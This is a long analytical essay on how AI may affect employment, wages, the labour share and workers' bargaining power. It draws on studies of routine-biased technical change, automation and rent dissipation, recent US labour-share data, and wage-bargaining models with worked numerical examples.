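Surveys about job losses miss the effect of AI when a firm responds to it by hiring less. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study that adopted Copilot because of a review made about 16 fewer technical hires a quarter, or 64 a year if this continued. Such a firm could truthfully tell the New York Fed that it had made no layoffs because of AI, and its employees could truthfully tell Dixon that they had not lost a job to AI. The graduates who would have filled those posts can't report the loss either, because they never saw an advert.

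Surveys can detect some of this hidden replacement by asking about tasks. In July 2026, Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed Americans whether AI now did all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, most often analysing data. The colleague may still have plenty of other work, or may have left without being replaced. To distinguish these cases, a survey would have to ask employers how many people had left each role, how many they had replaced, and who or what was doing the work now.

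## Pay: wage gaps, polarisation and lost premiums

An employer that needs less of some kind of work can hire fewer people to do it or pay them less. So far, studies of payrolls and firms have mostly found reduced hiring. Pay is still worth examining because jobs and wages changed in a distinctive way when computers spread through offices and factories, and that pattern could recur with AI.

### Routine tasks and the shrinking middle

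In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked which tasks computers take over. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Bookkeeping is largely routine by this definition, even though it takes training. Driving through city traffic was not routine in 2003, although most adults could do it, because nobody could write down the rules for it.

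In their model, computers can fully replace people at routine tasks, so the price of computing sets the pay for routine work. Cheaper routine work makes non-routine work more valuable, as when a thorough database search improves a lawyer's research. If both kinds of work have equal weight in production, and ρ is the price of the computing that replaces one unit of routine work, pay per unit of work is

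routine pay = ρ

non-routine pay = 1 / (4ρ)

Halving the price of computing therefore halves pay for routine work and doubles pay for non-routine work. Some people switch, while those who are much better at routine work stay and earn less.

Autor and colleagues tested the model by combining official job descriptions with census and survey data for 1960–1998. From the 1970s, Americans did less routine work and more analysis and communication, mainly in industries that computerised quickly. The change was small in the 1960s and sped up in each later decade. It also occurred among workers with the same education, so more schooling alone can't explain it. The model accounts for an estimated 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998.

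Computers of that era neither replaced nor greatly helped people doing manual work that requires adapting to each situation, such as cleaning or caring. Much routine work paid mid-range wages, so automating it should produce wage polarisation, in which pay or jobs grow at the top and bottom of the wage scale relative to the middle.

In the United States, middle-skill occupations made up 60 per cent of jobs in 1979, 49 per cent in 2007 and 46 per cent in 2012, according to a paper by David Autor quoted in Job Market Monitor (2014). Autor and David Dorn found in 2013 that the share of American working hours spent in low-paid service work grew by about 30 per cent between 1980 and 2005. In areas that had specialised in routine work, employers adopted computers faster and more of the less educated workers moved into service jobs. Pay in those areas also grew more at both ends of the scale.

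*Explaining job polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) documented a similar change in employment across 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. In a 2011 working paper, Goos and colleagues compared possible causes and found that the automation of routine work mattered most, moving work abroad played a part, and changes in how countries set wages explained little.

### How much of this technology explains

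The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, disputes this account. It says middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since at least 1950, long before most offices had computers. Low-wage occupations remained below 15 per cent of employment and became more important only in the 2000s. The institute concludes that no available theory based on technology adequately explains three decades of American wage trends.

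*Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe* uses its own measure of tasks for 1995–2007 and finds that routine work was not concentrated in middle-paid jobs. In most European economies, higher-paid jobs grew relative to others, which is equally consistent with a general rise in demand for skill and with the automation of routine work. The OECD treats automation as the main cause of polarisation but notes that the share of low-skill jobs did not rise everywhere.

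Computers may still have played a large role in the long decline of middle-wage jobs, since the shift away from routine tasks was small before they spread. But because the decline has been so long, it can't be used to date a technology's arrival. The evidence for polarisation is also stronger for jobs than for pay. In Autor and Thompson's study, bookkeepers lost jobs to computers while their pay rose, so pay doesn't necessarily fall for those who remain in a declining occupation.

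### Why AI may leave a different pattern

In 2003, Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer systems could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, because programmers had to specify every step. Language models learn from examples instead, so they can do much of the well-paid work that earlier computers could only support. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites a company's estimate that the workers most exposed to AI earn about 47 per cent more than unexposed ones.

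The effect on wage gaps depends on whom AI replaces and where those people go. Here are four possibilities, with invented hourly pay:

| | Senior professionals | Junior professionals | Clerical staff | Service workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60 | $36 | $24 | $15 |
| Computers replace routine work | $66 | $40 | $22 | $16 |
| AI replaces professionals at all levels | $48 | $29 | $24 | $15 |
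| AI replaces juniors and complements seniors | $66 | $30 | $24 | $15 |
| Displaced juniors take clerical and service jobs | $60 | $30 | $21 | $13 |

Mid-paid clerical workers fall behind both higher- and lower-paid workers only when computers replace routine work. If AI replaces professionals at all levels, senior professionals' pay drops from four times service workers' pay to 3.2 times, which a newspaper might report as good news about inequality. If AI replaces only juniors, the main change is a wider pay gap within the occupation. If displaced juniors look for other work, pay falls in jobs that AI can't do, because more people compete for them.

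Polarisation is therefore a sign of only one kind of automation. An economist who waits for the middle of the wage distribution to shrink could miss AI replacing workers in other ways.

### Why firms automate the best-paying jobs first

People with the same skills often earn different amounts. For example, one warehouse may pay well because it has a strong union, while another pays as little as it can. Economists call the extra pay at the first warehouse a rent, meaning pay above the least a worker would accept for the job. That minimum depends on the worker's outside option, which is what they would get if they and the employer failed to agree. Extra pay for danger or scarce skills is not a rent.

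*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) argues that firms have the strongest reason to automate jobs that pay a premium over what the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour but could get only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $24 an hour. The firm saves $3 an hour by using the machine, and the worker moves to a $20 job and loses $7 an hour. The firm would not replace a similar worker who already earns $20, because the machine would be more expensive.

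The economy as a whole loses $4 an hour, because the machine uses $24 of resources to free a worker whose time is worth only $20 elsewhere. Without the premium, the firm would not have bought the machine. Automation can therefore be profitable for a firm and still make the country poorer, which cannot happen in the competitive models described earlier.

For a group of workers, such as young men without a degree, the additional loss is roughly

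loss from vanished premiums = share of the group's tasks automated × average premium in those tasks

If machines take over 10 per cent of a group's tasks and those tasks paid 35 per cent above what the workers could earn elsewhere, the group's average pay falls by 3.5 per cent. This loss is in addition to the displacement effect, which lowers pay even in jobs without a premium.

Premiums also affect how losses vary within the group. Its lowest earners have no premium to lose, so their pay falls only because demand for the whole group has dropped. Workers further up lose their premiums as well. Losses may be smaller again at the very top if machines cannot do some of the best-paid jobs, which would make a graph of pay changes from the lowest to the highest earners U-shaped.

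### Lost premiums between 1980 and 2016

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born in the US. They estimated how much of each industry's fall in labour share came from robots, specialised machinery and software, then assigned the lost tasks to groups based on who did that industry's routine jobs in 1980.

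Pay changes within groups followed a U-shape. For every additional 10 percentage points of tasks a group lost, pay fell by about 16 per cent among its lower earners and by 25 to 30 per cent between its 70th and 90th percentiles. Near the 99th percentile, the fall was about as small as among the lower earners.

They then checked whether workers had moved out of jobs with high premiums. Nobody can observe a premium directly, so they used several indirect measures. For example, people seldom quit a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere, so a low quitting rate suggests a premium. The estimates were:

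| Evidence used | Premium in the automated jobs |
|---|---|
| Larger pay losses among a group's higher earners | 37% |
| Pay differences between industries and occupations in 1980 | 39% |
| Pay cuts that laid-off workers took in their next job | 20% |
| How often people moved to another employer | 28% |
| How often people quit into unemployment | 45% |

The central estimate is 35 per cent. Adjusting for working conditions, to separate premiums from compensation for unpleasant work, lowered one estimate from 37 per cent to 28. All five rely on the same measure of automation, so an error in that measure would affect them all.

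Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 per cent of the growth in inequality between these groups to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost premiums. Automation raised the average real wage by only 0.5 per cent over 36 years, but would have raised it by about 4.5 per cent without those losses. Lost premiums also cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains.

The productivity result is less certain than the wage pattern because it assumes that automation cut the cost of every automated task by 30 per cent, a figure taken from industrial robots. If office software saved more than that, the net gain was larger.

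These estimates end in 2016, before generative AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found tentative signs that premium losses were larger in the earlier part of their period, as one would expect if firms automate the most overpriced work first. If firms do the same with AI, the early losses should be largest among people who earn more than others with similar skills, for instance because their employer is unusually generous. The pay that laid-off workers get in their next job would then be an early sign of replacement, while pay in the remaining jobs might not change at all.

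### What has happened to pay since ChatGPT

Pay has hardly responded to AI in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' American payroll data or Bonin and colleagues' Danish data. But the American data cover only base pay, so they would not show the loss of a premium paid in shares. A programmer who earns $150,000 in salary and $50,000 in shares would lose a quarter of their total pay if the employer stopped granting shares, but their base pay would stay the same.

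In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment company Apollo report the opposite, finding lower pay but no detectable effect on employment. They used difference-in-differences to compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, and counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's index of Claude use. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7 per cent weaker. The estimated loss was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent among service workers, but there was no significant effect among top earners.

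Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary. The headline 6.7 per cent figure therefore seems to mean that pay ended up that much lower than it would otherwise have been, not that annual pay growth was 6.7 percentage points slower.

The design has two weaknesses. First, only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). If each had equal weight, a 30 per cent fall in one would lower the average by 2.7 points. Second, the figure for service workers can be based on only a few occupations.

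The other weakness is the comparison group. After the pandemic, labour shortages raised pay in restaurants and other low-paid work that AI hardly affects. Exposed occupations could have fallen behind for this reason alone, especially at the bottom of the wage scale, where Edlich and Slok found the largest losses. Their result is a reason to watch low-paid office and service work, but it is weak evidence that AI has already cut pay there.

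Vanguard, another investment company, reached the opposite conclusion. According to a summary on Human Progress, its analysis found that pay and employment had both grown faster over two years in the occupations most exposed to AI, with real wages up 3.8 per cent. Vanguard scored occupations by what AI could assist with or take over, while Apollo used records of what people do with Claude, so the two may have compared quite different occupations. The faster growth is also weak evidence that AI helped, since demand for such work may have been rising anyway.

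An analysis by J. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed, another regional branch of the US central bank, suggests that studies of all exposed workers may find that AI raises or lowers pay depending on which occupations they include. Davis separated occupations by their experience premium, which is how much more experienced workers earn than beginners. Where experience adds little to pay, greater AI exposure went with slower wage growth. In occupations with a larger experience premium than 90 per cent of others, it went with wage growth about 0.2 percentage points faster. Davis argues that AI replaces beginners in both kinds of occupation but complements experienced workers only where they know things that aren't in textbooks.

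Davis also argues that wages and employment should both fall if AI were simply automating jobs (reported in Fortune, 2026). The bookkeeper example shows that this claim is too strong. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise.

### When average pay rises because juniors are missing

Suppose a firm employs ten juniors on $50,000 and ten seniors on $100,000. Five juniors leave, and because AI can do their work, the firm doesn't replace them. The five graduates who would have filled the posts take other jobs at $35,000. Everyone who stays at the firm keeps the same salary.

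| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay at the firm | $75,000 | $83,300 | +11% |
| Average pay at the firm if the mix of juniors and seniors is held constant | $75,000 | $75,000 | 0% |
| Average pay of everyone who holds or would have held the 20 posts | $75,000 | $71,250 | −5% |

The same event looks like a large raise, no change or a loss, depending on which workers the average includes. If the firm also cut every remaining worker's salary by 5 per cent, its average pay would still be almost 6 per cent higher than before.

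A fall in the share of junior staff may have raised average pay in computer systems design, where pay has risen by 16.7 per cent since autumn 2022, according to Dallas Fed figures in The Dallas Express. But it probably explains only a small part of the rise. If people under 25 earned half as much as others and their share of the workforce fell from 10 to 5 per cent, average pay would rise by 2.6 per cent. Most of the increase must come from something else, such as higher pay for experienced staff.

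At the Danish firms that adopted AI, the number of employees with less than two years' tenure was also about 24 per cent below trend by late 2025, and the workforce was ageing. Newcomers usually earn less, so this alone should have raised average pay. If average pay stayed flat before adjusting for this change in staff, people with the same experience may be earning less than they would have without AI.

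Holding the mix constant corrects the firm's average but still leaves out the graduates it never hired. Following the same people over time doesn't work either, because most people's pay rises with experience, and someone who has never had a job has no earlier salary to compare. A better test would compare starting pay for the same job from year to year, since employers can lower offers to new recruits more easily than they can cut existing salaries. It would also compare each year's graduates with earlier ones who had the same qualifications, whatever jobs they ended up in, so that any premium they missed out on would count as a loss.

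## The labour share of income

Unlike average pay, the labour share reflects firms' decisions not to hire graduates, because an unfilled post lowers the total that employers pay for work just as a pay cut does. It also covers displaced workers who find jobs in other industries. But many things besides AI affect the labour share, including how statisticians calculate it.

### What counts as income from work

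Wages, bonuses, tips and employers' pension contributions are clearly labour income. Income that is part pay and part profit is harder to classify. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) gives the example of an Uber driver, who earns money both by driving and by supplying a car. Tax records show what the driver has left after expenses, but not how much of it is pay.

Suppose the driver keeps $30,000 for 1,500 hours of work. If employed drivers earn $18 an hour, statisticians can assume the driver's time is worth the same and count $27,000 as labour income. Or they can assume labour's share of the driver's income is the same as in the rest of the economy. If that share is 62 per cent, labour income is $18,600. The official American series, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), uses the first method. Karabarbounis prefers the second, partly because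 many people accept lower earnings in return for being their own boss.

He constructs six measures for the United States, which treat self-employment, housing, government and the corporate sector differently. The national accounts for 2019, which he reproduces, show how much definitions matter:

| Definition | Labour share in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay divided by gross domestic product (GDP) | 53% |
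| Without taxes on production, all self-employment income counted as profit | 57% |
| Without taxes on production, self-employment income divided like other income | 62% |
| Without taxes on production, all self-employment income counted as pay | 65% |
| As in the third row, but also without depreciation | 76% |

Karabarbounis favours the third definition, along with a measure that covers only corporations. The US accounts treat corporations as having no self-employed owners, so the corporate measure avoids guessing how to divide such owners' income between labour and capital. However, corporations produce only 50 to 60 per cent of GDP.

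### What moves the share besides automation

Almost all the income from housing counts as capital income, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. If housing grew from 10 to 12 per cent of the economy and labour received 65 per cent of all other income, the labour share would fall from 58.5 to 57.2 per cent. A larger government sector raises the labour share because the national accounts assume that government makes no net profit, so most of its output consists of pay.

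Depreciation, the wear and ageing of equipment, can also lower the share. Suppose a company pays $60 to workers and $30 to owners, and needs $10 to replace old equipment. Labour receives 60 per cent of gross income. If the company switches to equipment that wears out faster and replacement costs rise to $20, labour's share falls to about 55 per cent, even though workers and owners are paid the same as before. Karabarbounis notes that the spread of computers and software has had this kind of effect. Data centres full of short-lived AI chips could add to it.

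Stock options can distort the timing of the labour share, because the American national accounts count many of them as pay only when employees exercise them, which may be years after they did the work. If an AI company gives an engineer options this year and she exercises them in 2030, the measured labour share will be too low this year and too high in 2030.

Changes to American tax law encouraged the many doctors, lawyers and financiers who own the firms they work for to take their earnings as business profits instead of salaries. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the labour share's decline to this relabelling.

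Before about 2000, the labour share usually rose when unemployment was low, because workers could push for higher pay. Bernstein points out that it is now falling despite low unemployment, so a weak job market can't explain the fall.

### The American record

After the Second World War, the official labour share stayed mostly between 60 and 65 per cent until it began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr that EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes. It peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960, as Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives the figure for early 2000, just before the long decline. The figures from 2017 to mid-2026 below are calculated from the bureau's November 2026 indices of labour costs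 and prices:

| Period | Labour share, nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| 2017 | about 56.5% |
| First quarter of 2024 | about 54.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 54.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | about 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share for the second quarter at 52.9 per cent. In September it lowered the figure to 52.8 per cent, which newspapers reported as a record low. An annual revision then raised it to about 53.4 per cent, but Barr still cited 52.8 per cent a week later, on 12 November. The third-quarter figure of 53.0 per cent is now the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau plans to revise that figure on 8 December.

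A broader measure has also reached a record low. Employees' pay made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is lower than most others to begin with because it leaves out everything the self-employed earn and includes housing, so a fall below half doesn't mean that workers have just lost their majority share of income.

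The size of the long decline also depends on the measure. Karabarbounis's main estimate is a fall of about 7 percentage points between the Second World War and 2022, while the official series fell by more than that between 2000 and 2017 alone. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the official series came from how the bureau estimates self-employed people's pay.

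The labour share has also fallen in most of Europe and Asia and in emerging economies. Karabarbounis estimates a worldwide decline of about 6 percentage points since 1980. But Autor and Kausik find that the average share in ten European countries and Japan rose slightly between 1995 and 2021. Both findings can be right if most of the decline in those countries came before 1995. Firms everywhere can buy much the same AI, so a fall only in the United States would suggest a cause specific to that country.

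### Rival explanations

Computers and other equipment have become much cheaper relative to other goods. In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated that this explained about half of the worldwide decline in the labour share. Their explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, and economists disagree about whether it is that high. Autor and Kausik cite studies with estimates from 0.5 to 1.5, and their own are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for the other countries. If the elasticity is below 1, as they estimate, cheaper capital would have raised the labour share.

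The automation explanation doesn't have this problem, because automation lowers an adopting firm's labour share whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement outpaced the creation of new tasks after 1987, which supports this explanation, although some of what they measured as displacement may be the effect of market power or offshoring.

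The national labour share can fall even if no firm changes how it produces. Suppose a dominant firm pays 40 per cent of its income to workers and its smaller rivals pay 65 per cent. If the dominant firm grows from a fifth of the industry to two fifths, the industry's labour share drops from 60 to 55 per cent. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found in 2020 that much of the decline in the American labour share came from this kind of shift towards "superstar" firms, and that the share fell most in industries where sales became more concentrated.

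Dominant firms may also charge more than they could in a competitive market. Simcha Barkai estimated in 2020 what American firms' capital should have cost them and found that this cost and pay had both fallen as shares of income, while the remainder, pure profit, had grown. Nobody can observe the cost of capital directly, so the result depends on how he estimated it. Phillips quotes a JPMorgan economist, Michael Feroli, who finds that returns on capital jumped around the pandemic and have stayed high. If firms were only using more of a cheaper input, competition should eventually have pushed those returns down.

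Employers may have gained power over workers as well as customers. Efraim Benmelech and colleagues found in 2022 that American wages were lower where few employers competed for workers, especially where unions were weak. This could explain part of the decline in the American labour share. But the share has also fallen in countries with very different unions and labour laws, so causes specific to the United States can't fully explain the decline.

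The evidence that globalisation lowered the labour share is also mixed. Elsby and colleagues found that the share fell more in American industries that faced more competition from imports, which suggests that firms moved labour-intensive work abroad. In a simple trade model, this should have raised the labour share in the countries that received the work, but the share also fell in emerging economies.

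Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible root cause, though he acknowledges that this may not be the dominant view. He also stresses that the causes overlap. Software, for example, can both replace clerks and help a large retailer take customers from small shops. Evidence that dominant firms are a cause therefore doesn't always count against technology.

### Is AI behind the recent fall?

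AI can't explain most of the decline. The official share fell 10.9 points between early 2000 and the third quarter of 2026, but it had already fallen about 7.4 points by 2017 and 9.2 by early 2024. Even if AI caused the whole decline since early 2024, it would account for only 1.7 points.

The bureau's data also show what drove the recent changes. Bernstein gives a simple formula, which is approximately correct if prices are those that firms charge for their output:

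change in labour share = growth in hourly pay − growth in prices − growth in output per hour

| Period | Hourly pay | Output prices | Output per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | +4.5% | +4.1% | +2.1% | −1.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | +4.0% | +7.0% | +2.1% | −5.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | +2.9% | +2.0% | +3.6% | −2.7% |

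The last column shows the change in per cent, so a fall of 1.7 per cent is about 0.9 percentage points.

If AI were replacing workers quickly, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. Over the past year it grew at about its average rate since 1947, while prices rose much faster than usual. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this inflation to oil. When oil becomes more expensive, producers' profits rise and the labour share falls, even if no workers lose their jobs. The third quarter looks more like the effect of AI, with strong productivity growth and almost no growth in hours worked. But quarterly productivity figures vary widely. In 2025 the annual rate of growth went from −0.1 per cent in the first quarter to 4.5 per cent in the third.

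Roytburg also interviewed Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who argues that the productivity gains behind high profits largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of older automation, restrained hiring and investment. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer firms.

A comparison of labour shares in industries that use AI heavily with those in other industries would be a better test. Profits by industry are a poor substitute, but they show how mixed the pattern is. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, reports these increases between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026:

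| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronics | 303% |
| Chemicals, largely drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
| Food processing | 47.5% |
| For comparison: GDP, not adjusted for inflation | 53.5% |

The computer and information industries are closely linked to AI, unlike the fossil fuel and drug industries. The computer industry's profits show how AI can lower the labour share without replacing anyone. A chip design company with few employees and very large profits raises capital's share of national income, even if its customers use the chips for work that nobody did before.

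Spending on AI equipment affects the labour share less than its size suggests. American net imports of large computers, mainly AI servers, rose from about $50 billion a year in 2023 to an annual rate of $450 billion in summer 2026, according to Roytburg. Buying an imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, so GDP doesn't change. The server lowers the labour share only if it later earns income for its owner that isn't matched by higher pay.

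### Rising wages with a falling share

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after adjusting for consumer prices, while the labour share fell. This can happen whenever output grows faster than pay. Autor and Kausik argue that the fall in the share can itself raise wages.

They imagine an economy that can choose how much of its production relies on capital while the amount of capital per hour of work stays fixed. If production relies entirely on labour, workers receive everything but produce little, because the machines stand idle. If it relies entirely on capital, output may be high but workers receive none of it. The wage is highest somewhere in between. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the formulas are

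output per hour = k^(1 − s)

wage = s × k^(1 − s)

where s is the labour share and k is capital per hour. If k is 20, the results are:

| Labour share | Output per hour | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.82 | 1.46 |
| 60% | 3.31 | 1.99 |
| 50% | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| 33% | 7.37 | 2.46 |
| 20% | 10.99 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 14.82 | 1.48 |

As the labour share falls from 80 to 33 per cent, wages rise because workers receive a smaller part of a much larger output. Below 33 per cent, output no longer grows fast enough to make up for the smaller share, and wages fall. Autor and Kausik prove that the wage-maximising share depends only on capital per hour, k (in the example, the share is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of k). They estimate that the actual share is above this level in all twelve countries they studied.

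The proof assumes constant returns to scale and competitive markets. It also applies only when more automation really does raise output.

The estimate that today's labour shares are too high is much weaker than the proof because it depends on the units used to measure capital. Wages can rise while the labour share falls, but the data don't show that workers would gain from a further fall.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

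Some economists have asked whether the capital share could be used to predict a sharp acceleration in economic growth. William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), examined the idea that computing and AI will cause such an acceleration once the economy passes a certain point. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily enough, the capital share should rise steadily and productivity growth should speed up.

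Nordhaus looked for these and other signs in economic data. The capital share had been rising, but productivity growth had not accelerated as the theory required, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

The share of American business income that doesn't go to labour rose from 36.1 per cent in early 2000 to 47.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take about 80 more years to reach 80 per cent. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947.

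Neither figure rules out a sudden change. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can stay stable until AI takes over the last essential work, after which it starts to fall towards zero. A rising capital share can also be a false alarm, because it includes profits from market power, which don't make the economy grow faster. A rising capital share together with accelerating productivity would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

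### Why the national share reacts slowly

Suppose AI replaces 10 per cent of labour costs in an industry that produces 5 per cent of the economy's output. If the industry pays 53 per cent of its income to workers, like the rest of the economy, and all the lost pay becomes capital income, the national labour share falls by

0.05 × 0.53 × 0.10 = 0.00265, or about 0.27 percentage points

The labour share would fall from 53.0 to 52.7 per cent. It has fallen by that much every eight months, on average, since 2000, and the revision to the second-quarter figure was more than twice as large. If the change took five years, it would lower the share by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which rounding could hide.

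The true effect would probably be smaller. If AI costs a fifth of the wages it replaces and the industry passes the rest on as lower prices, customers can spend the savings elsewhere. About half of that spending pays for other people's work, so the national share falls by only about 0.15 points. For larger changes, without this adjustment, the falls would be:

| Industries affected, as a part of output | Labour costs replaced | Fall in the national labour share |
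|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.27 points |
| 5% | 50% | 1.3 points |
| 25% | 10% | 1.3 points |
| 25% | 30% | 4.0 points |

AI could therefore halve an industry's labour costs while lowering the national labour share by only slightly more than it fell between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The change would be much easier to detect within the industry, but the industry's labour share can understate it if the industry buys AI as a service. Suppose the industry has an income of $100 billion, pays $53 billion in wages, and replaces a tenth of its labour with AI. If it buys its own machines and the lost wages become capital income, its labour share falls from 53 to 47.7 per cent. If it instead pays the same $5.3 billion for an AI subscription, this counts as a purchase from another industry. Its income then falls to $94.7 billion, and its labour share falls only to 50.4 per cent. The rest of the effect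 appears in the AI company's industry, so researchers who studied only the industry using the AI would miss slightly more than half of the fall.

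## Bargaining power: what can be measured before jobs are lost

The labour share moves noticeably only after many employers have cut pay or jobs. But workers can lose bargaining power earlier, as soon as their employer could use AI instead of them. Translators, for example, can lose it once their agency can get a usable draft from a machine.

Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School gave Quartz (2026) an example from law firms. A junior associate could once demand 20 per cent of what they billed. Now they bill more but take only 10 per cent, because the firm could use AI instead if they asked for more. They would have to bill twice as much to earn the same. The example is illustrative, not measured, but a short formula shows why it is plausible.

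### How the option to automate lowers pay

Suppose a worker produces $50 an hour for an employer and could get $20 an hour elsewhere. If the two agree on a wage, they create $30 an hour that neither would have otherwise, and they bargain over how to divide it:

wage = b + β(p − b)

Here b is the worker's outside option, p is output and β is the worker's share of the gain. If the worker and employer split the gain equally, β is 0.5 and the wage is $35.

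Now suppose AI can do the whole job at a cost of c, which is less than p. Without the worker, the employer would still earn p − c, so hiring the worker is worth only c to the employer. The two now bargain over c − b:

wage = b + β(c − b)

| Cost of AI per hour | Wage | Employer's profit with the worker | Employer's profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | $35 | $15 | $0 |
| $40 | $30 | $20 | $10 |
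| $25 | $22.50 | $27.50 | $25 |

The employer keeps the worker in every row because that is more profitable than using the AI, but pay falls by 36 per cent from the first row to the last. The worker loses the job only when the AI costs less than $20.

The formula assumes that AI fully replaces the worker. If AI works better with a person than alone, pay can rise. Suppose the worker and AI together produce $70 an hour after paying for the AI. If AI alone would earn the employer $10, the wage is 20 + 0.5 × (70 − 10 − 20) = $40, more than the worker earned before AI. If AI alone would earn $30, the wage is $30. Experiments that don't test AI working alone are therefore no better at predicting pay than at predicting replacement.

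The formula also assumes that the employer can switch to AI at once, and that the threat to switch affects the wage even when switching would leave the employer worse off. In another standard version of bargaining theory, only a credible threat counts, so AI has no effect on pay until it costs less than the current wage. Suppose an employer earns $15 from a worker paid $35. The employer would not switch to AI that costs $40 and earns it only $10, so the wage stays at $35. AI that costs $25 would earn the employer $25, so the wage drops to $25.

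Finally, the worker's outside option stays at $20, which is unrealistic if other employers can buy the same AI. If the outside option fell to $15, the wage in the last row would drop to $20.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that falling pay also makes automation less attractive. In its model, people who keep their jobs can earn little more than the cost of the machines that would replace them. Layoffs may then be rare only because pay has fallen far enough to make them unnecessary.

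### Studies of the threat before generative AI

In *Robots or Workers?* (2020), Leduc and Liu built this threat into a model of the American business cycle. A firm with an unfilled job first checks whether automating it is cheap enough. If not, it looks for a worker, knowing that it may be able to automate the job later if it finds nobody. This option makes an empty job worth more to the firm, so the firm can hold out for a lower wage. Automation is most profitable in a boom, so the threat grows when workers would otherwise win raises. The option also encourages firms to create jobs, so employment can rise while pay stagnates.

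Between 1985 and 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people fluctuated about 40 times as much as real wages. Leduc and Liu's model reproduces this, but they had fitted it to those data. When they removed automation from the model, the ratio fluctuated only about 9 times as much as wages. The threat of automation is therefore a possible explanation for sluggish wages, but none of their data measure that threat.

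Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, tested the idea with American survey data and an index of how easily machines could do each occupation. Pay was lower in occupations that were easier to automate, especially where unions were strong, as the formula predicts. AI at $25 cuts the wage from $44 to $24 if β is 0.8, but only from $26 to $21 if β is 0.2. Workers with a strong union lose more, but they still earn more than workers with a weak one. The lower pay could also come from other problems in the same occupations, such as competition from imports.

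In German manufacturing, unions seem to have protected workers instead. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that exposure to robots raised employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Unions can win higher pay, which leaves workers with more to lose when employers threaten to automate, but they can also make that threat harder to carry out. The two studies' results may differ because a different effect was stronger in each country.

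Arnoud also found that experience raised pay less in threatened occupations. Hau (2026), in *Kompetencer, tempo og fordeling*, expects a similar problem with generative AI in Denmark, where negotiators often justify higher pay by pointing to workers' skills. That argument weakens if AI narrows the gap between experienced and inexperienced staff.

### A test with generative AI

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared American occupations in finance, information, professional services and similar industries before and after ChatGPT's release. They used official wage statistics up to 2025, and job adverts and online career profiles up to June 2026. Because they compared occupations within the same industry or firm, a firm-wide hiring freeze can't explain their results. The table compares an occupation more exposed than 90 per cent of the others with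 one more exposed than only 10 per cent:

| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay in 2025, official statistics | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay in 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in 2026 | −10.8% |
| Moves directly to another job | −28.8% |
| Moves into lasting non-employment | Not significant |
| Employment | Not significant |

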